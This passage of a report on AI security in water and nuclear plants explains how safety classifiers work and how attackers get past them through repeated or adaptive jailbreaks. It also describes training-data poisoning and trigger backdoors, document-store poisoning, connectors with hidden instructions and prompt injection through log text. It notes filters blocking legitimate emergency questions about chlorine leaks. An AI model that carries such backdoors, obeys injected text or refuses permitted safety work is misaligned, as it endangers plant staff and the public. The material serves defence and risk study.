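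*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage classifier system that Anthropic built to run alongside Claude and stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a "probe", a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a danger score for each token. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the score passes a threshold, a small LLM scores the question and answer together. The software blocks the exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

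Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. Classifying the question and answer together closes this gap.

An action rule is ordinary software between the model and its tools. It might let the maintenance assistant save a draft work order but not issue one. Clever wording can't override such a rule, but the rule catches only what an engineer has programmed it to check. Some products also use a model to check actions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the "auto mode" in its coding and browsing products combines probes that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

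Plants also use models to filter their own data. CISA lists AI that warns operators of equipment faults at Purdue level 2 and AI that looks for threats in combined OT and business data at levels 4 and 5. These models usually direct people's attention rather than block anything themselves, so a miss may leave a real alarm at the bottom of a long list. An LLM that sorts security logs is vulnerable to prompt injection because an intruder can write some of the text in those logs, for instance by choosing a username.

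### Why attackers can get past them

Apart from fixed action rules, these filters are statistical. A classifier learns a boundary between harmful and harmless examples, and an input unlike any of those examples can fall on the wrong side. The developer can move the threshold to catch more attacks, but the filter will then block more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early version that prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The same group later reduced this to 0.38%, and Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for the two-stage system.

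An attacker can also learn from each refusal and try again. Attackers who adapt this way defeat most published defences, according to a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that Anthropic cites.

Adding a second filter helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when the misses are identical. Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. The design is sensible, but the company doesn't report how often both layers fail on the same attack.

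Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between some of their classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Two LLM classifiers gave these exchanges more similar scores than an LLM classifier and a probe did. Pairing the probe with one LLM classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two LLM classifiers, and used less compute. All of them were trained on much the same data, so the benefit probably came from the probe examining the exchange in a different way. An operator that buys a second filter built on a similar model may get less protection than it expects.

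A filter can also be too weak for the model it guards. AISI points out that an attacker may be able to talk to the main model in a language that a smaller monitoring model doesn't understand.

### A hundred attempts

Take a filter that misses 2% of attacks. This is a plausible figure for current systems: TechRepublic reports that between 2.9% and 3.8% of indirect injections succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

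1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%.

The attacker passes even odds at the 35th attempt. Halving the miss rate to 1% still leaves a 63% chance over 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as Anthropic's coding tests show. With the injection probes switched on, the weaker version of the automated attacker succeeded in about 2.05% of its attempts on Claude Fable 5.1. At that rate, 200 independent attempts at each of the 40 scenarios should have broken 39 or 40 of them, but the attacker broke only 18. Its success rate averaged about 4.6% in those 18 scenarios and was zero in the other 22.

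In an older result, the gap between the formula's predictions and the measured success rates grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, whereas a capable attacker improves. The stronger version of Anthropic's attacker broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, again with the probes on. The formula may not apply to copies of one document. If a hundred waterworks use the same filter and receive the same data sheet, the filter may well pass or block all hundred copies.

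### Fifteen hundred false alarms

Suppose a utility's filter checks 150,000 harmless inputs a month, including questions, retrieved passages and log entries, and wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 1,500 false alarms, or about 50 a day. If the filter also catches the only real attack that month, about one alarm in 1,500 is genuine. Checking them all at five minutes each takes 125 hours, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

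The filter correctly passes 99% of harmless inputs, but harmless inputs outnumber attacks so heavily that false alarms still far outnumber real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only one input in 150,000. CISA therefore tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. A vendor can't make this comparison for a plant without knowing how often the plant is attacked, which the plant's operators may not know.

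A second filter can take over much of the checking. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the utility's 150,000 inputs would produce about 8,250 automatic second checks and 75 alarms. But that system detects questions about weapons in general traffic, and a filter for injected instructions in maintenance documents may do much worse.

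### When a filter blocks the right question

Many waterworks disinfect their water with chlorine, which is also a chemical weapon. If a cylinder leaks, an operator might ask an assistant how far the gas will spread and which chemicals on the site would make it worse. A filter trained to stop people from planning a chemical attack could easily block this question. Staff at a nuclear plant could have the same trouble when they ask about the dose from a radioactive release.

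There seems to be no public account of this happening during an emergency, so the danger is inferred from how filters behave elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe was more likely than their other classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions. Their 0.05% rate comes from general traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with toxic gas or radiation. The rate could be much higher in a plant where staff ask about these things every day. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters still block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model.

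Over-blocking can also be hard to notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. An operator knows to look elsewhere after a refusal, but may not realise that a weaker model has answered.

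Action rules can cause the same problem. A rule that limits any change in pump speed to 10% would prevent a malicious command from stopping the pump, but would also prevent the assistant from stopping it when a pipe bursts. A plant could ask its supplier to relax a filter, as Anthropic does for some vetted organisations, but this would also relax it for an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. CISA recommends planning how staff will bypass or replace an AI system that fails. For the chlorine leak, this means keeping the emergency procedure where staff can read it without the assistant.

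### Comparison with a safety interlock

The float switch in the waterworks' tank is a safety interlock, a device that forces equipment into a safe state when it detects a dangerous condition. Its required response fits in one sentence, and a technician can test it by raising the float and checking whether the motor stops. An interlock with three on/off inputs has eight possible input combinations, and one with ten has 1,024. Engineers can test every combination if the circuit has no timers or memory that make its response depend on earlier events.

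Testers cannot try every possible input to a text filter because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs just ten tokens long. Testers can only try a sample and estimate an error rate, and an attacker will look for inputs outside that sample.

An interlock can still fail if the float sticks, a wire corrodes, or an engineer sets the wrong height. It also protects against only one thing. The float switch will stop an overflow, but it won't stop a false work order from causing a bearing to overheat. However, its behaviour doesn't depend on anything written in a document.

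CISA says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), and warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. It says in the same guidance that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators' processes mature. An anomaly detector might detect a subtle fault before any reading reaches a fixed limit, but if it replaced the limit, the plant would lose a check that engineers can test completely. It would be safer to run the detector as an additional warning and keep fixed limits, such as a float switch, in place.

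### How much layered filters raise the cost

Layered filters make attacks harder, and the cleanest evidence comes from testing the same model with and without them. Anthropic ran attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded without the extra filters and none succeeded with auto mode, which adds them. But the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who had studied it.

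In the coding tests, the stronger attacker was harder for the probes alone to stop. When Anthropic switched them on, Claude Opus 5's failure rate fell from 91% to 18%, so the attacker needed about five times as many attempts per success. But the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell only from 19% to 16%, which suggests that a filter that works well with one model may add little to another.

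Other studies measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break the second's. AISI links the improvement to the extra layers that several companies had added, although the two systems also differed in other ways. AISI has found a "universal" jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested.

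For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $58, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for either model. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, so an expert might spend much less.

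The evidence for the newest classifiers is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious weakness in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

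Nearly all of the jailbreak results concern weapons and hacking, where companies have spent the most on filters. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. A false temperature limit for a bearing isn't in any of these categories, so an operator can't assume that a filter that costs a would-be poisoner thousands of dollars to defeat will slow down someone who changes the limit from 80 °C to 110 °C.

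## Corrupted training data, document stores and suppliers, and leaked plant information

The attacks described so far begin once an assistant is running, but an attacker can also start earlier by corrupting something that goes into the assistant, either before installation or through a later update. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the term "AI supply chain" for everything an AI system depends on, including training data, model files, document stores, software libraries, cloud services and update channels.

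The table shows this chain for the waterworks' maintenance assistant. Another company trains a base model on a huge amount of general text, and the assistant's vendor then fine-tunes it, meaning the vendor trains it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. There seems to be no public study of a poisoned assistant in a plant's real acceptance tests, the trials a buyer runs before putting a product into service, so the last column is based on laboratory work.

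| Part | Who could alter it | Would acceptance tests notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Anyone whose text gets into the training data; the developer's staff; anyone who reposts the model's files | Unlikely, if the bad behaviour needs a trigger |
| Fine-tuning data | The vendor, its contractors, and the plants and suppliers that provide examples | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Document store | Suppliers, translators, clerks, or an intruder using one of their accounts | Only if a test question retrieves the altered document |
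| Software connectors | The connector's author; anyone who controls a code library it uses | Possibly, if somebody reads the code and everything the connector sends to the model |
| Updates | The vendor, or an intruder in its systems | Only if the plant repeats the tests after every update |
| Hosting | Administrators at the cloud company or the plant; an intruder | Not if the change comes after the tests |

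### How poisoning and backdoors work

Poisoning means corrupting training data or a document store so that a model gives wrong outputs. In the simplest case, the output is wrong whenever the subject comes up. If the vendor's training examples all wrongly give 110 °C as the limit for a bearing, the model will probably repeat that number, and a tester who asks about the bearing will see the error.

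A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a part number, is present. The corrupted training data contains examples that pair the trigger with the wrong output, along with many normal examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the trigger tends to produce the wrong output. An engineer can't find the trigger by reading the program, because no line of code contains it.

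*Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026), a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes two possible attacks on AI models at a nuclear plant. (IIoT, the Industrial Internet of Things, refers to networked sensors and devices that supply data to AI models.) An attacker could alter sensor logs or a vendor's maintenance data before training, so that a predictive model learns to treat the early signs of a fault as harmless. A backdoored model from a vendor might suppress alarms only when several sensors show specific values at once. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper supports them with older experiments on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

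A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost never type it by chance. Even poisoning without a trigger can get through a test that doesn't cover the affected subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) found that corrupted models could still do well on common medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* compared copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned medical data. The clean copies scored between 80.2% and 81.9% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and the poisoned ones scored between 78.9% and 81.5%. The largest gap on any of the three benchmarks was 6.5 points, for a model poisoned on drug questions. A hospital with only the poisoned copy would not have noticed that gap, though somebody who could compare it with a clean copy might have.

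### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most outsiders could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each one's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

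The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the models' text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models ended above 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Poisoning 0.1% of that model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

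The group found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total, even when the group increased the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to notice, and one that changes a single temperature limit might take more documents to plant. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

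Hu, Hu and colleagues filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn models of up to 4 billion weights into agents. The backdoors survived and worked more often in the larger models. After the first stage, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size, so these benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The strongest results required poisoning 0.1% of the first-stage data, far more than 250 documents, but some attacks still worked with about half a million poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 experiment.

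A vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model also inherits any backdoor in it. El-Khatib and Madani expect nuclear companies to build on existing base models because training one from scratch costs too much, and they warn that fine-tuning is unlikely to erase a dormant trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this in three coding agents. Clean fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and further training with reinforcement learning left it at about that level. The backdoors persisted, as El-Khatib and Madani warned, but fine-tuning weakened them more than the two had suggested. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects the fine-tuning can prepare a more durable backdoor.

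### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing a doubtful batch of data with plenty of clean data can increase the risk rather than reduce it.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had produced for other users. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. Earlier work had shown that a model can pass a habit to a copy of itself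 through apparently unrelated output.

Similar effects appeared in other experiments:

| Training data | Behaviour tested | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | German answers to "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b | German answers to "Michael" | 0% | 98.7% |
| Examples of cheating on simple tasks | Harmful or hostile answers under the poisoned examples' instructions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
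| Images of digits, some marked and mislabelled | Reading other marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment kept the training set at 970 examples, so about 194 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones had a larger effect than 970 poisoned examples alone.

The likely explanation concerns what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the German, and training favours the task because it is the larger feature. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so the habit doesn't show. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified model:

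*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n<sub>p</sub>* + *c*/(*a* + *q n<sub>c</sub>*)).

Here *L* is the fraction of the habit that shows when the trigger is present, and *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison in everything except the trigger and the habit. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the researchers chose the constants for illustration, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.

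Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. Nearly all of these experiments used fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. Nobody has tested the effect in the first stage of training or with full fine-tuning of larger models. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before the effect appeared.

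The finding still matters for how a vendor checks its data. If a vendor collects work orders from ten plants and tests each batch separately, it could miss a batch that has no effect alone but becomes harmful when mixed with the others. Any feature unique to that batch, such as the plant's name, could become the trigger. The vendor would have to test a model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that include those features. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source before mixing, but have not tested this.

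### Documents can be removed, but training cannot

An attacker with no access to training data can instead plant false text in the document store. The text only has to turn up in a search, and it doesn't need the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested a chatbot that answered from 21 million Wikipedia passages. Five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer between 91% and 100% of the time.

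The rates were lower in a store of building rules, which is closer to a plant's paperwork. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), five planted passages removed the correct value from about 60% of answers and replaced it with the attacker's value in 22% to 27%. The replacements are more worrying because a planner would probably notice a missing limit. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often when the store held more correct passages on the question. A bearing limit that appears in a manual, a drawing and several old work orders is therefore harder to falsify than one that appears only once.

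A poisoned store is also fairly easy to repair. In one test in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), planted passages changed 90 of 100 answers to the one the attacker wanted. When the researchers removed the passages and asked again, 87 of the 90 answers no longer contained it. The operator first has to find the passages, but citations can help. In the experiment on building rules, when a question had five planted passages, the answers cited nearly all of them among about a dozen references. However, deleting a document does not recall the work orders that staff have already printed from it. If the waterworks files those orders in the same store, the false limit will remain there in the orders.

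Nobody can delete a document from a trained model in this way, because the document's influence is spread across the weights. The operator can go back to an earlier version, if that one is clean, or ask the developer to train the model again without the poisoned data. Further training can weaken a backdoor but may leave some of it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe complete removal without damage to the model's normal performance as unsolved in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which sums up a research programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2019.

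The programme found two main ways of detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. This second method was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a backdoor.

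Later results are more encouraging, at least for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detected backdoors by examining how fine-tuning had changed the weights. The original method also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used a different training speed. A correction removed both false alarms, but the detection threshold for one family of models was based on a single clean example. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts, which required no access to the weights, and found triggers in about 2% of rounds. That rate could be useful because a tester can run many rounds, but the method found no triggers in one of the six models tested.

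### Connectors, updates and hosting

Connectors link an assistant to other systems, such as the work-order database. Many use the Model Context Protocol, which also appears in NIVA's proposed architecture. Each connector sends the model a written description of its tools, which the model relies on to decide what to do. The user often sees only a shortened version, so an attacker can hide instructions in the full text.

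Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a connector built like a malicious one but without the harmful function to three public directories. All three accepted it, even though its documentation disclosed the test. The researchers then gave a mock directory of eight ordinary connectors and four malicious ones to 20 people, who struggled to tell them apart. An infrastructure operator probably won't let staff install connectors from a public directory, but a vendor's developers might install them.

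A connector can also change after somebody has approved it. Some common installation tools fetch the latest copy every time the connector runs, so its author can win trust with a harmless version and later replace it with a malicious one. The operator can prevent this by locking the connector to one version and reviewing each change. In tests on five language models, attacks through malicious connectors succeeded about 66% of the time. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that simple versions of such attacks lose most of their effect as a task gets longer, but it also presents one that lasts.

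Model updates raise the same problem, because an acceptance test covers only the version tested. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, it may change without the operator doing anything. If it runs on site, the operator can test each update first, but slow testing leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. El-Khatib and Madani describe this dilemma for networked sensors, where very strict validation can delay security fixes.

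Whoever runs the computers can replace the model's files or read the documents. Diablo Canyon's system is installed on site, so a cloud company can't do this, but the plant's own administrators still can. Running a model locally also doesn't protect against a backdoor planted before delivery.

### One fault at many sites

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent systems at once. Two assistants with the same fault are therefore a poor check on each other. Suppose a planner asks an engineer at another waterworks to confirm a bearing limit with a second assistant. If both assistants read the same altered manual, both will probably give the wrong limit, and the planner will trust it more because they agree.

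A shared service such as NIVA creates this dependence openly, but assistants from different vendors may also share a base model without their buyers knowing. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised model, software library, store or update channel could affect many operators. However, only 23 of the 226 sources in their review dealt with failures spreading between systems, which they call comparatively sparse evidence. The concern rests mainly on how these systems are built. Sharing also helps because more people may notice an error and one correction reaches every site.

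An inventory of AI components, often called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, versions, datasets, libraries and connectors in a product, and can reveal some of these dependencies. If researchers announce that a model is compromised, an operator with a good inventory can quickly check whether any of its tools use it. The operator can also see whether two supposedly independent tools have the same base.

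The inventory can't show whether a listed model contains a backdoor. It may include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, which confirms that the operator's copy matches the developer's. But if someone poisoned the training data, the developer's copy contains the backdoor too. A vendor may also keep its training data secret or not know what its own suppliers used. According to Thapa and colleagues, the software that makes these inventories is still immature, and operators often can't list every dependency. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

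### Staff, public chatbots and memorised text

Any inventory will also miss tools that staff use without approval, often called shadow AI. An engineer troubleshooting a pump fault might paste a wiring description and an alarm log into a public chatbot. The text is then stored on another company's servers, and the account terms determine how long it stays there and whether it becomes training data. *Generative AI Cybersecurity and Resilience* (Radanliev, Santos and Ani, 2025) attributes the risk to organisations adopting AI faster than they build safeguards.

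Hospitals have a similar problem with clinicians who paste patients' records into consumer tools. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends approved tools with access controls, and contracts that govern how the supplier handles data. It isn't clear how common the habit is at power or water companies, because reliable figures are hard to find.

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and later repeat them. Thapa and colleagues say this happens under some conditions and worry that models could leak network layouts, configuration files, procedures and passwords, but they don't show that any plant has lost information this way. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on confidential procedures can't easily remove them from the weights or restrict them to certain users. In a document store, an administrator can delete a procedure or limit who may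 retrieve it. Document stores can also leak, and Zhou and colleagues mention earlier research in which carefully written prompts made RAG systems repeat private documents word for word.

### Older results on classifiers

El-Khatib and Madani also warn of three attacks that use repeated queries, but the experiments they cite date from 2015 to 2017 and mostly involve classifiers and other predictive models:

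- **Model inversion** reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs, for example by changing an input step by step and keeping the changes that raise the model's confidence.
- **Membership inference** determines whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it.
- **Model extraction** uses many questions and answers to build a working copy of the model.

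These results are weak evidence of how much an LLM that answers questions about manuals would reveal. They are more relevant to the predictive models at Purdue levels 0 to 3, such as one that estimates the chance of a bearing failure. El-Khatib and Madani suggest that inversion could expose a reactor's load profile or the condition of its equipment. Extraction may be the bigger danger to safety, since an attacker with a copy of a fault detector could search offline for faults that it misses. The attacker would first need a way to send the model many queries, which a well-separated control network should make difficult.

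### One searchable store

The most direct way to steal plant information through an AI assistant is to log in with an employee's password and ask for it. At Diablo Canyon, staff could spend days searching decades of records, and a thief would have had the same trouble. Once a plant puts its drawings, procedures and fault reports in one searchable store, an intruder can ask which pumps share a power supply or which repairs are overdue. The assistant will find the relevant pages and may explain them, so the intruder needs less time and less knowledge of the plant. A log of the staff's own questions could also help an intruder, because people tend to ask about equipment that isn't working.

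## From a false output to a physical effect

In the waterworks example, the wrong limit of 110 °C does damage only if someone or something uses it, no check catches it, and the bearing then runs hot with nothing to shut the motor down. A technician can use the limit by following the assistant's advice, or an agent can use it by changing a setting with one of its tools.

Thapa and colleagues describe how an AI assistant's false output might cause physical effects in an electricity grid through a human operator. The assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' advisories, one of which an attacker has altered, and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The switching puts more stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the wrong information, which slows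 the recovery. The scenario is hypothetical, but psychologists have studied its central step, the operator's decision, for decades.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly weighing it against other information. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured it in a task that resembles control-room work. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked unaided, and 42 had an automated aid that named the fault.

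The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. Only one of the 14 unaided students got that fault wrong.

Eleven of the 18 opened every reading they needed to see the contradiction, then ordered the wrong repair anyway. Only the students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the decision and asked what each student had seen. Eleven of the 88 had followed a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened every necessary reading, four had looked but could not correctly recall what they saw, and one knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. A record of a planner opening the supplier's data sheet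 is therefore poor evidence that the planner compared the numbers.

The aid also helped with ordinary faults. In the first experiment, students with the aid diagnosed nearly all of them correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Plant managers have good reason to want such a tool, and staff will usually be right to follow it.

Trained nuclear crews may be more careful. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) summarises work by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. The project tested a computerised procedure system that shows a green tick when the plant meets the condition for a step and a red cross when it doesn't. When the experimenters made the system show the wrong symbol, unlicensed operators working at a training centre noticed false crosses but missed false ticks, perhaps because only a cross interrupts the work.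 In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their training required. Bye's slides give no sample sizes and don't establish how much this checking adds to the crew's workload.

None of those systems was an LLM. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested a manipulated chatbot on 15 people who were setting up a Windows computer. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some, and three followed none. People generally trusted the bad advice on antivirus software because its false justification matched what they already believed. The sample is small, and setting up a laptop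 is different from operating a pump, but the experiment comes close to the attack that concerns the waterworks.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

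Some people who agree with an AI's wrong answer would have reached it on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis gave it themselves in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%). Physicians who could not see it made the same error in 19 of 47 (40.4%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Hard cases probably mislead both people and models, so an acceptance rate measured without a control group can exaggerate the effect of the advice. The life-support experiment is stronger evidence because its control group did so well.

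People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task. Participants followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they more often failed to follow correct advice. If a plant simply tells its staff to distrust the assistant, they may ignore its true warnings.

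Seeing the aid fail seems to work better than a warning. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid make a mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. But the lesson may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training. Those participants became better at catching missed alarms but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

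Making the aid more transparent may do little. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed a manoeuvring aid's advice 56.6% of the time when it was wrong and 75.3% when it was right, and a more transparent version made no significant difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. Checking a temperature limit against a long manual also takes extra work.

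Direct evidence from nuclear staff who use LLMs is missing. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers and concluded that nobody had yet studied trust in LLMs under the particular risks of a nuclear plant. The question is becoming more pressing because Nuclearn plans to build decision support for operators using data from plant simulators, according to Halldale.

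### Lost practice and too many alarms

Over-reliance can also weaken the skills of the people who have to take over when the assistant fails. In the last part of the first life-support experiment, all the students worked without the aid. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions had become much better at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand. Those whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse at this, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. The loss appeared after only two hours with the aid, and Manzey and colleagues think the experiment may understate the loss over months or years. Operators at a waterworks would need those manual skills immediately if they switched off the assistant after an attack.

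Alarm fatigue occurs when a system raises alarms so often that people respond more slowly or stop responding. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. An attacker could exploit alarm fatigue by making an assistant issue dozens of harmless warnings about a pump before the real fault begins.

The attacker could also cause harm without a false statement, by making the assistant leave out the real warning. An operator who relies on its summaries may then take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

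### An agent's route to the pump

Suppose the waterworks turns its assistant into an agent with three tools. The first creates work orders. The second operates the engineering software used to write the PLC's program and load it onto the device. The third changes the pump's speed through the SCADA system.

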